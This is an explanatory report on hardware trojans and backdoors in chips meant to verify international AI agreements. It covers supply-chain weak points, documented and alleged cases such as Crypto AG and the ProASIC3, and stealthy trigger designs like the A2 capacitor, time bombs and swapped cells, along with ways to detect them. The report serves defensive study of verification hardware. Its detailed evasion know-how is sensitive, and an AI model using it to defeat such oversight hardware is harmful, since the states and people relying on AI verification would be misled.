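# Hardware trojans and design backdoors in chips that verify AI agreements

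## What a verification chip does and where it could be corrupted

A verification chip measures, records or signs evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. Researchers have proposed such chips for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a state might promise not to train AI models above a certain size, and other states would want evidence that it was keeping the promise. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. A trojan in a verification chip could make its evidence worthless, or let an attacker use the chip against the party that agreed to host it. Many of the proposed chips do not exist yet, but the process that would produce them already exists and has known weak points.

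In this field, as in computer security, the Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) observes that some agreements would put each state in both roles. A state that demands to examine its rival's chips should then expect its rival to demand the same.

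### The chip's job

Under the RAND scheme, organisations with clusters of thousands of high-end AI chips would confidentially declare what machines they own and what they ran on them. The Verifier then has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and that no large piece of work is missing from the list. Baker and colleagues distinguish between using features built into the AI chips for this and using separate devices attached to them.

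Built-in features let the Prover's AI chips help verify their own compliance. The essential feature is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, including its firmware (the low-level software that operates the device). That software can keep the chip behaving in ways that allow checks, and it can sign messages with a private key that the Prover can neither read nor overwrite. The chip could then issue a signed certificate that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. Attestation is a signed statement about the firmware or software that a device is running.

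A verification chip would also have built-in metering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers them a poor basis for policing an adversary because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Separate devices monitor AI chips from outside. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between servers or individual AI chips. Sensors log power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Other trusted chips check these recordings against the Prover's declarations for mismatches, such as a cluster that drew much more power than the declared work should need. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions power meters and bandwidth monitors that could detect tampering and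 attest remotely to their readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more intrusive version, a secure processor beside the AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can interact with.

The choice between the two designs changes the examiner's task a good deal. Built-in features have direct access to the code and data, but the chip that runs the work also produces the evidence about it. One design that Ansari discusses would spread 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and take up less than 1% of its area. Each block is small enough to study closely, but it shares the chip with billions of transistors that could interfere with it (an H100 has about 80 billion). Fixing a flaw may require replacing the whole chip, and Baker and colleagues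 estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A separate device can work with existing AI chips, and its designer can give up speed for security. But it has to infer what the AI chip did from external measurements, and a Prover can hide work within their margins of error.

In either design, the evidence can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that proves its location by answering signed queries. If the Prover extracts the private key, it can fake the location.

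### From source code to finished device

Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. They rarely write all of this code themselves, because large chips contain IP cores, which are circuit blocks licensed from other companies. An employee, an intruder in the company's network or the supplier of an IP core could add malicious logic at this stage with a small amount of code. This stage is convenient for an attacker because every later step will reproduce the addition.

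Software then turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers usually add test circuitry at this step so that factory equipment can access the chip's internal state. If that circuitry stayed open, an attacker would have the same access. The companies that write the design software, and contractors who run it, could also alter the netlist. An outsider cannot easily repeat the step to check it. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design, and warn that the software may not give the same output twice.

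The next product is the layout, the geometric drawing of every layer, which is usually sent to the foundry (the factory that makes the chip) as a GDSII file. Most of it consists of standard cells, ready-made gates that the software takes from a library, places and wires together. Anyone who works on the layout could add gates in empty areas or reroute wires, and the supplier of the cell library could corrupt a cell that then appears thousands of times. The designer may not have the full drawing, because for some blocks the designer works with outlines and the foundry fills in the real geometry just before production.

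A mask shop converts the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. The shop adjusts the shapes to compensate for light spreading during printing, so a mask never exactly matches the layout. Someone at the shop could substitute an altered pattern, and every chip printed from that mask would have the change.

The foundry has the most direct access to the silicon. It can edit the layout before ordering masks, or alter the chemistry of existing transistors without changing the wiring. It can also keep two sets of masks and make the change in only some batches. An examiner who receives samples could then miss the change, because the party that chooses the samples may know which batches are clean.

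Packaging companies then mount the finished pieces of silicon, called dies, in a housing, often next to memory or other dies. They could swap a die or add a small one. At about this stage, someone tests each chip and writes its unique identity keys into tiny fuses. Anyone who copies those keys can forge the chip's signatures without a trojan.

Firmware is added last, and part of it can keep changing after the chip is made. The first code to run is often in read-only memory, which the factory fixes in the silicon and nobody can update. The rest arrives as signed updates, and the hardware vendor normally holds the signing key. A device could pass an examination and be running different firmware the next day, with a valid signature.

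### Trojans, bugs and kill switches

Engineers describe a hardware trojan by its trigger and its payload. The trigger is the condition or circuit that activates it, for example a particular sequence of values arriving at an input. The payload is what it does once active, for example subtracting from a count of operations before the chip signs the total. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active, such as a circuit that leaks a weak signal.

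The term "backdoor" is broader and covers any deliberate hidden way to control a device or read its secrets, whether in circuitry or firmware. A hidden circuit that reveals a signing key is both a trojan and a backdoor. A secret password in the firmware is a backdoor but not a trojan, because it doesn't change the circuit.

Accidental bugs can have the same effect, and they are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in security features of Intel's and AMD's processors. They also describe a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that held a high security certification. A backdoor is intentional and a bug isn't, but the circuit doesn't show the difference. A missing check on a memory address looks the same whether an engineer forgot it or left it out on instructions. A bug that only the vendor knows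 about is as useful to the vendor as a backdoor, so the distinction matters much less to the Verifier than it does later to states deciding whether to accuse someone.

A kill switch can also resemble a trojan, since it has a condition and an effect. Under one licensing proposal that Ansari describes, an AI chip would fall to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Unlike a trojan, this switch is disclosed, so both parties know that it exists, what sets it off, what it does and who can issue licences. Harack and colleagues point out that the Prover could even run the licensing system, as long as the Verifier can see it working. A disclosed switch is still worth checking for an undisclosed one. If the circuit accepts a second key that the parties never agreed on, whoever holds that key has a backdoor into a feature whose presence nobody will question.

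### What each side fears

The Verifier fears that a corrupted chip could make false reports. It could undercount operations, omit a session from its log, or attest to approved firmware while running something else. The Prover would then have signed evidence of compliance, which may be worse for the Verifier than having no evidence at all.

The Prover fears that the device will spy on it or damage it. AI companies hold valuable secrets, above all their model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, and a network tap sits directly in the path of such data. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest, among other measures, that both sides vet shared designs and that the Prover limit what the devices can transmit. Disconnecting the devices from the internet would also stop the Verifier from easily messaging many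 of them at once, which coordinated sabotage would probably require.

Espionage does not always require a trojan. Harack and colleagues consider sealed, movable data centres whose locations a military wants to keep secret, with sensors inside to show that nobody has opened them. Even if every component worked as designed, a Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, note exactly when each data centre's sensors register it, and work out the locations from a few such events.

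The threats also differ in how many chips must be corrupted. Large-scale AI work, as Baker and colleagues define it, occupies thousands of chips for months, so a Prover that wants to hide such work behind false reports needs many corrupted chips, and a random sample has a fair chance of including one. A spy may need only one. Harack and colleagues describe a single modified part inside a protected group of AI chips, where data circulates unencrypted, and random sampling is unlikely to catch it.

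### Whom the examiner has to distrust

The easiest adversary to deal with is a dishonest foundry that works for an honest designer. The designer has good reason to trust its own RTL, netlist and layout, and can use them as a golden reference, the known-good model with which a suspect chip is compared. According to Baker and colleagues, hardware security research often starts from this case, or from a dishonest assembly or testing company, though they note exceptions.

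The structure of the industry largely explains this. Companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The designer is the customer with something to lose, and it already holds the files needed for the comparison. It can also skip some of the hardest checks. For example, it doesn't need a way to prove to outsiders that a layout matches the RTL, because it can check that itself.

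If the designer is dishonest, the examiner has no golden reference. When the backdoor is in the RTL, a perfect match between silicon and layout shows only that the foundry copied the backdoor accurately. The examiner has to establish that the chip matches its claimed design and, separately, that the claimed design is free of backdoors. Other safeguards also become unreliable, because the designer normally signs the firmware updates, supplies the reference measurements with which a Verifier would compare a firmware attestation, and publishes the performance figures from which a Verifier would calculate how much work a cluster could have done. Baker and colleagues think each of these problems may have a solution, but none of the solutions is routine.

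The third adversary is a state that can direct both designer and foundry. Baker and colleagues assume that designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the Verifier, coordinated by one government. An examiner then cannot use one company's records to catch another. The Prover's operators are also part of the conspiracy and can supply a trojan's trigger when they choose, so the trigger can be as complex as the attacker likes. Several of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said that such scenarios differed from the ones they usually work on.

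Verification under a treaty has to deal with these harder cases. The leading AI chip companies are mostly in the United States and allied countries (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A Chinese Verifier checking Nvidia chips in an American data centre would have to consider that the US government could pressure the designer, and an American Verifier checking Huawei chips would have the same worry about the Chinese government. But as Baker and colleagues mention, governments that have signed an agreement can grant access that no ordinary customer could expect, including on-site inspection.

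### How much assurance is enough

Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance, meaning that a state that attacks its own verification chips should leave evidence an inspector can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot physically prevent diversion, but its material accounts, inspections and remote surveillance make detection likely. Ansari's reasoning is partly economic. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a very capable state.

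The more demanding standard is a chip that stays secure even when a top-tier state can examine it in a lab. O'Gara and colleagues call for anti-tamper techniques that withstand well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". Experts disagree widely about whether this is achievable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware mechanisms useful between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

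Tamper-evident seals and sensors reveal changes to a finished device, so they miss a trojan that was already in the layout. Ansari considers compromise at the design, packaging or foundry stage the more serious threat from states. The economics also favour the attacker, because one edit affects every chip in a production run. The IAEA standard can therefore cover trojans only if inspectors can find them in the chip or its design files. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can do this with the most advanced finished chips, unless both sides built them cooperatively.

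Detecting tampering after the fact helps the Verifier more than the Prover. A Verifier that discovers a falsified log weeks late can still expose the violation and respond to it. A Prover whose model weights have already leaked gains much less from proof of how it happened, so it has reason to insist on protections that work from the first day, such as a physical limit on how much data the device can send out.

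## Hardware backdoors found or alleged in real products

Examiners have limited time, so it makes sense for them to look first for attacks that somebody has carried out. Few cases are public, and the quality of the evidence varies widely. Intelligence agencies' own documents support the first two cases below, independent researchers found the next three by testing products, and the last two rest on accusations made without a device or circuit that others could inspect.

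### Rigged by the vendor, or opened in transit

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought it in 1970. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The reporters had obtained both agencies' internal histories of the operation. A former German intelligence coordinator confirmed the operation on the record, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded later in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

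The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped design the machines' encryption so that the output looked sound to customers but was much easier to break for anyone who knew the weakness. Some friendly governments received secure versions. The weakness was part of the original design, not a circuit added later, so an inspector who compared a machine with its drawings would have found that they matched.

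According to the Washington Post, Mengia Caflisch, an engineer hired by Crypto AG in 1978, worked out attacks on the company's products and then wrote a stronger algorithm, which went into 50 machines before managers stopped it. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War in 1982. A company representative told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler and that their main machines were safe, and they kept buying. For decades the company denied that its machines were rigged, but the CIA's and BND's own papers eventually confirmed it.

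In the second documented case, the NSA tampered with equipment without needing the vendor's help. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden, in which a manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would later connect back to the NSA, repacked it and sent it on. Photographs showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it had no part in this, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later offered to ship equipment to addresses with no visible connection to the real customer.

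This precedent is worrying for verification chips. Even if neither the designer nor the factory tampered with the chip, the device that arrives at the data centre could be different from the one that passed examination.

### The ProASIC3 key

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it, and the configuration is often a valuable secret. The American company Actel designed an FPGA called the ProASIC3 in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, marketed the chip to military buyers among others and promised that nobody could read a configuration back out of it. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) showed that the configuration could be read out.

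The researchers started with Actel's own design software, whose output files contain the commands it sends to the chip's JTAG test port. They then tried commands that the files did not contain. Many of these had data registers behind them, so they evidently did something, and one required a 128-bit key. To find the key, the researchers measured the chip's power draw while it checked their guesses. Actel had designed the checking circuit to leak very little information this way, and the researchers estimated that finding the key with ordinary equipment would take about 2,000 years. With their own, more sensitive sensor, it took about a day. The key unlocked the configuration data and allowed them to rewrite protected memory. Because the function is in the silicon, no update can remove it.

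Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) reproduces Microsemi's statement, which described the hidden function as an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said that it disabled the facility in all shipped chips and that only a customer's passcode could open it. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reported that Microsemi also said it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not been in contact. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the function only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, that Microsemi did not tell customers about the fuse, and that the same key worked in four of the company's chip families.

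Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that he had found the factory test interface. The function therefore exists, and the remaining dispute is over what to call it. In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), the security consultant Robert Graham had made a similar guess, that the chip might have a higher security level with a default key that customers didn't know about. Even so, he thought Microsemi's reply ignored the real problem, that researchers had read data the company said nobody could read in any mode.

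Skorobogatov and Woods accept that most manufacturers leave undocumented test commands in their chips, but they call this one a backdoor because it bypasses the protection of the customer's data. They also found traces of the scheme in Actel's design software, and took these as proof that somebody put it in the chip deliberately. I see no reason to doubt that it was deliberate, but the traces would be the same whether it was meant for testing or for espionage.

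Early headlines blamed China. The researchers had invited that reading with a letter to government officials, also posted on Skorobogatov's web page, that described an American chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Skorobogatov denies that they ever accused the Chinese, and the traces in Actel's software point to the designer. Graham also thought it highly improbable that a factory had added anything so complex, though he noted that a factory could flip a bit and turn a disabled function back on. The researchers had a scanning technique to promote, backed by a patent and a company, Quo Vadis Labs. That is a reason to discount some of their language about attacks on nuclear power plants, but not the finding, since Microsemi confirmed the interface.

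### The universal key in Fudan's cards

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card developed by the Dutch company NXP and used in hotel locks and many other access systems. Its encryption has been known to be weak since about 2008. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a compatible chip, the FM11RF08S, with countermeasures against every known attack that needs only the card. The study *MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024), from the French security company Quarkslab, describes a backdoor in the FM11RF08S.

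Philippe Teuwen sent commands outside the documented range to an FM11RF08S card and found that it accepted an extra kind of authentication, protected by a key that he did not have. He found the key by collecting encrypted responses from several sections of one card, computing the keys that could have produced each response, and looking for a key common to all of them. The same key worked on every FM11RF08S he tested. With it, anyone who holds a card for a few minutes can recover the keys that the customer has set. A card with 32 random keys took 17 minutes and 22 seconds, and the worst arrangement took just under 33 minutes. A supplier that recorded 36 bytes from each card before delivery could later break the keys almost at once.

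Fudan's previous chip, on sale since at least 2007, had the same kind of backdoor with a different key. That key also opened cards from the German company Infineon and some NXP cards made between 1998 and 2001. In a September 2024 update, Quarkslab (2024) reported a third key, specific to another Fudan chip. The researchers had found Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and warned that many buyers probably don't know whose chips they have. Fudan does not seem to have replied in public.

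Teuwen leaves open why the three companies' chips share a key. One innocent explanation would be that all three inherited a test function from a common design. But NXP's later cards accept the extra commands only with the customer's ordinary keys, which suggests that NXP dropped the universal key, while Fudan's 2020 chip has a new one. I find the new key the most telling detail, because somebody at Fudan presumably knew that the function existed and chose the key for it, in a product that Fudan advertised as harder to crack. We still don't know whether the key was for engineers on the test line or for somebody else.

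### The ESP32 commands

The ESP32 is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth microcontroller made by the Shanghai company Espressif, which had sold more than a billion units by 2023. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found undocumented commands in the chip's Bluetooth controller, including some that read and write its memory. Tarlogic's press release called them a "backdoor", although its researchers' conference presentation had not (All3DP, *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove 'Debug Commands' Anyway*). Tarlogic argued that the commands could help an attacker in the supply chain or hide other backdoors, but it withdrew the word after other specialists objected (CNX Software, 2025).

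Part of the objection to calling the ESP32's undocumented Bluetooth commands a backdoor was that such commands are common. The blog flyingpenguin noted that Bluetooth's specification reserves a range of commands for vendors' own use and that these were in that range. Chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments have similar ones. Espressif (2025) replied that the commands were debugging tools and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet. *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, a technical post by a member of Espressif's security staff (Jain, 2025), makes the stronger argument that in most products only code that already has full control of the chip can issue the commands, so they give an attacker nothing new. The exception is a less common arrangement in which a separate host computer controls the ESP32 over a serial cable. An attacker who has taken over that host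 or can reach the cable could use the commands. Espressif promised to document all its vendor commands, and by late May 2025 it had released software that blocks access to the debugging ones.

I think the objectors were right about ordinary products, but their argument doesn't carry over to a verification chip. It assumes that taking over the host is the hard part, and under an AI agreement the Prover may own the host, the cable and the building. Attacks on the ProASIC3 and the Fudan cards require having the device in hand, which the Prover may also have. When a vendor replies that an attack "requires physical access", an examiner should assume that the Prover routinely has that access.

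### Accusations without a device

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny extra chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, at subcontractors' factories in China. It said that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 unnamed people had confirmed the tampering. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually specific denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said that it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a broader report, which described earlier US investigations and alleged tampering with the servers' start-up firmware as well as added chips. Supermicro also rejected that report.

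Bloomberg has stood by its reporting on Supermicro, but the reports are weak evidence that the attack happened. If the first report was right, thousands of boards with an extra chip should have been in circulation, and a laboratory could have photographed one and taken it apart. Nobody has publicly produced one. The attack is still technically plausible and closely resembles the NSA's interceptions, so an examiner should look at the circuit board as well as the chip.

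The accusation against Nvidia's H20 is more relevant to AI agreements. The H20 is a reduced-performance AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It offered no analysis of the chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that allow remote access or control, and its chief security officer, David Reber, later argued in a post that any built-in kill switch would help hackers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could check which country a chip is in. Nvidia described it as an optional tool that customers install themselves.

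No technical finding appears to have followed the summons. The December software doesn't confirm the accusation, but it shows that a vendor can add location checks in software to chips it has already sold, so a denial about hidden circuits doesn't fully answer the accusation. Both governments also had trade reasons for their statements. China was encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips, and American politicians wanted tracking to stop smuggling.

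Disputes like this one would probably also arise under a treaty. A state can allege with little effort or risk that a chip contains a backdoor, and the vendor can't prove that it doesn't. Without an agreed method of examining the chip, they have no way to settle the dispute.

### Where the proven cases came from

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry adding a trojan to someone else's honest design. Crypto AG's weakness and the hidden functions in the ProASIC3 and Fudan's chips came from the design, and the NSA added its implants during shipping. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) refers to documented real-world cases of errors, backdoors and trojans, but its most specific example is an exploitable flaw in Intel's remote-management technology, not a malicious circuit. Baker and colleagues found that hardware security research commonly starts with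 a dishonest foundry as the adversary, although there is less public evidence for this adversary than for any other.

The absence of public cases is some evidence that foundry trojans are rare, but not much evidence that they are impossible. Researchers found the ProASIC3, Fudan and ESP32 functions by looking for undocumented commands. That method would very likely miss a circuit that stays inactive until a rare event, or a few transistors with altered chemistry. Taking a chip apart completely could reveal such changes, but Skorobogatov and Woods note that this is extremely expensive and fails when only a small fraction of chips are affected. A state that discovered a foundry trojan in its own equipment might also keep it secret.

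For planning, I would put undocumented test functions, vendor-held keys and substitution in transit first. All three have happened, they take few resources to carry out, and an examiner can look for them with modest equipment. A cipher or random-number generator that the vendor has quietly weakened also belongs near the top (the Dual EC generator in Juniper's firewalls later raised the same suspicion). Foundry trojans come after these, but they stay on the list because the risk of losing customers deters a foundry less when a government orders it to cheat.

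### Proving intent

Examination of the ProASIC3, the Fudan cards and the ESP32 established that each had a hidden function and gave strong evidence that someone built it on purpose, but did not show that it was built to be used against customers. Proof of that intent exists only for Crypto AG and the intercepted shipments, and in both cases it came from the perpetrators' own records.

More careful laboratory work would probably not establish why a backdoor was put in a chip. Chips need test access, so an innocent explanation is nearly always available, and a state that wanted a backdoor would be sensible to make it look like a forgotten test mode. Skorobogatov and Woods concede that an outsider who treats the chip as a black box cannot know who added an undocumented feature or at what stage. A new key, as in Fudan's 2020 chip, shows that the manufacturer knew about the backdoor, but it would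 take a memo or a witness to show its purpose.

One response is to build systems that can tolerate a flaw whether or not it was deliberate. Mavroudis and colleagues call such a system backdoor-tolerant and define it by how much damage it can withstand. Their prototype splits each secret key among several chips from different suppliers, so no chip holds the whole key and the secret is safe as long as at least one chip is uncompromised. If each chip independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three chips in a group were compromised would be one in a thousand. That estimate wouldn't hold if one government directed every supplier, because the chances would no longer be independent. Under an agreement, the two sides could each supply some of the chips.

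An agreement could also require the vendor to declare every command, test mode and key in a verification chip, and treat any undeclared one as a breach, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to prove only that an undeclared function exists, which researchers have repeatedly done.

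## How a hidden circuit stays dormant until it is wanted

The undocumented commands in the ProASIC3, Fudan's cards and the ESP32 were triggers, and researchers found them by searching patiently. An attacker who expects a careful examination would choose a trigger that nobody is likely to set off by accident.

A trojan needs a trigger mainly because people test chips before relying on them. If a metering chip subtracted from every count, the first run with a known workload would expose it. With a trigger, the chip gives correct results throughout testing and until the attacker wants it to stop. But the trigger takes up space. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that a more complex trigger is less likely to fire during a test but has more effect on the surrounding circuit. This makes it more likely to show up in images and power measurements.

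Trust-Hub, a website that publishes sample trojans for researchers, classifies trojans by whether they are always on, triggered by a condition inside the chip (such as elapsed time or temperature), or triggered by an outside input. An examiner needs finer categories, because counters, signal comparisons and altered transistors leave different traces.

### Combinations, sequences and chosen inputs

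The simplest digital trigger fires when several signals inside the chip take particular values at the same moment. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) gives an example in which the trojan inverts the value on one wire when two others both carry a 1. An attacker would use more wires and pick values that rarely occur together.

A trigger that checks an unusually large number of signals at once needs extra gates to collect them, and a connection from those gates to whatever the payload alters. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes how software can search a netlist for that pattern, but the search can fail. *Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, reports that other researchers have spread the check over several clock cycles, so that no single group of gates takes in a suspicious number of signals.

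A sequential trigger fires only after several events happen in order, so it also needs memory to track them. The trojans in *TroPUF* (2026) come closest to what an attacker might put in a verification chip. Their host circuits are physical unclonable functions. These circuits' answers to a numerical challenge depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so a Verifier can use them to recognise an individual chip. One trojan advanced a step each time it received the next of three specific challenges and went back to the start if the order was wrong. An examiner reading the netlist would see a few bits of storage that the specification doesn't call for.

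A second trojan in *TroPUF* combined segments of each challenge using bitwise XOR and compared the result with a hidden constant. The circuit never stores a challenge value, so searching the design for a suspicious one would not help. The drawback for the attacker is that the trojan activates by accident more often. If the circuit reduced a 64-bit challenge to 16 bits, for example, one random challenge in 65,536 would activate it.

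The attacker can also disguise the trigger as an ordinary message. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) presented a processor with such a backdoor. According to the University of Illinois' *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, King sent the machine a specially crafted network packet that made the processor launch malicious firmware, then logged in with a special password. The processor ran Linux and had no software bug for him to exploit. The gates that recognise such a message must be somewhere along the path of incoming data, so that path is a sensible place to start looking for them.

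### Counters and dates

A time bomb activates its payload without an outside signal. The simplest version is a counter that adds one at each clock tick and triggers the payload at a preset number. At one billion ticks per second, a 40-bit counter takes about 18 minutes to fill up and a 56-bit counter takes more than two years, so sixteen extra bits are enough to outlast almost any test programme. Designers test much less than that before manufacture. Trippel and colleagues put a typical simulation at millions of clock cycles, which at this speed is a few thousandths of a second of operation.

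The counter can also track uses, as in a third trojan in *TroPUF* that counted how many times the circuit started. It would stay inactive in storage and activate after enough starts. Some of the standard test cases for detection tools are time bombs. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists one that leaks data from an encryption circuit, one that shuts down a serial port and one that degrades the chip.

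Every time bomb has to store its count somewhere, and Trippel and colleagues built a detection tool based on this. They observed that a dormant time bomb never repeats a value, because that would lose the count, and never goes through all its possible values, because it would then have activated. Their tool monitors the storage in a simulated design and rules out any storage that does either. Running the same tests twice without a reset helps, since ordinary storage repeats its values while a time bomb's count keeps advancing.

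Researchers identified six trigger variants, including counters that advance irregularly and counters split across the chip. Their detection tool caught all six in four open-source designs, with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. In one processor it flagged 19 items, of which six belonged to the planted trojans and three were ordinary timeout and performance counters.

Harmless counters like those three would be a bigger problem in a verification chip, which needs to count operations, log entries or signed reports and may also keep the date. An attacker could use one of these counters and add only the gates that compare it with a chosen number. The tool would probably flag the counter, but the examiner would expect it to be there and would have to check everything connected to it.

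### Temperature, voltage and wear

A physical condition can also activate a trojan. Yang and colleagues describe earlier trojans that cause errors when the supply voltage dips, which suits an attacker who controls the power supply. Their own trojan is harder to trigger when hot, and they note that an attacker could tune the trigger to work only in the cold.

Ageing needs no trigger circuit. A factory could alter its process so that transistors wear out early and the whole chip fails. The proposal that Yang and colleagues cite for this was purely theoretical. The change would add no gates or wires, and a defender would have to destroy many chips to measure it. In a verification chip, early failure would also look like an ordinary fault. A Prover could report that its meter had failed, and the Verifier would lose its evidence until a replacement was installed.

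The Prover usually runs the cooling and power supply of the building where the chip sits, so it can produce an unusual temperature or voltage whenever it likes. An examiner should therefore test the chip over a wider range of temperatures and voltages than the data centre is supposed to use. This takes little effort, but it won't reveal a trojan that needs both a particular voltage and a particular input.

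### Trojans with no trigger

Trippel and colleagues call always-on trojans trivial to detect during testing, which is true if the payload changes the chip's results. But a payload can leave every result correct. Yang and colleagues describe a trojan of about 100 gates in an encryption circuit that slowly leaked the secret key through small variations in power use. It spread each bit of the key over many clock cycles to make the signal harder to notice. The extra power draw is present during the examination as well as afterwards, which helps the examiner.

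A factory can change a chip without adding gates, either by altering the chemistry of existing transistors or by substituting one standard cell for another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, compared cells from four manufacturing processes and found pairs in each that do different things but look the same in electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip. Many of the pairs were opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. They designed a working backdoor for a small processor by swapping such cells. Their result applies to one public set of images, and they acknowledge that more expensive imaging might tell some of the cells apart.

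### The A2 capacitor

Yang and colleagues designed A2's trigger to be both very small and hard to set off by accident. It stores a rough count as electric charge on a capacitor, which avoids the many gates a digital counter needs to store an exact number.

The attacker connects the trigger to a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1 when ordinary software is running. Each switch adds a little charge to the trigger's capacitor, but the charge constantly leaks away, so the capacitor stays almost empty under ordinary use. A program written to activate the trigger switches the wire so rapidly that charge builds up faster than it leaks. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit forces one stored bit to a new value. In the manufactured chips, reaching the threshold took about 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on the switching speed and the version of the circuit. When the switching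 stops, the trigger resets within a few millionths of a second.

The researchers put A2 into the OR1200, an open-source processor that can run Linux, and had the chip manufactured. They targeted the stored bit that records whether a program has ordinary or full privileges, so an ordinary program could take control of the processor. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 1/160,000 of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. A digital version needed 91 cells and roughly 30 times the space. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C.

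The researchers ran five benchmark programs at the same six temperatures, and none triggered A2. This is the main test A2 is known to have passed, but a manufacturer would run far more programs. The researchers also argue that detection methods based on power, temperature or timing would miss A2, though they did not run those methods on their chips. They base this on measurements and simulations. The processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts, and repeated measurements differed by up to 3 microwatts either way. In simulations, the trigger used half a microwatt or less and added a delay of 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03% of a clock cycle (the paper prints 0.33%).

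Checks on the design files would miss the trigger because, in the researchers' scenario, the foundry adds it to a layout that the designer made honestly, so the RTL and the netlist are clean. Even with the altered layout, digital simulation would miss the trigger because it ignores gradual changes in charge, and simulating a whole processor in enough physical detail would take too long. The researchers therefore had to manufacture the chip to find out whether the attack worked.

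An inspector could still find the parts A2 adds to a chip, which are one cell, a wire leading into it and another leading to the bit it changes. Yang and colleagues suggest searching images of the chip around the bits that matter most for security. In a verification chip, those would include the bits that open the test port, allow access to the signing key or mark a report as valid. They also recommend adding trusted circuits that monitor the chip while it runs. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) later proposed on-chip detection for this type of trojan.

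A verification chip with fixed firmware would be a harder target for A2 than a processor that runs anyone's programs, because the attacker couldn't load code to make the wire switch. But sending the chip many messages in quick succession might have the same effect. Limiting how fast the chip accepts messages would help only if the trigger were connected to circuitry that comes after the limit.

### What could wake a verification chip

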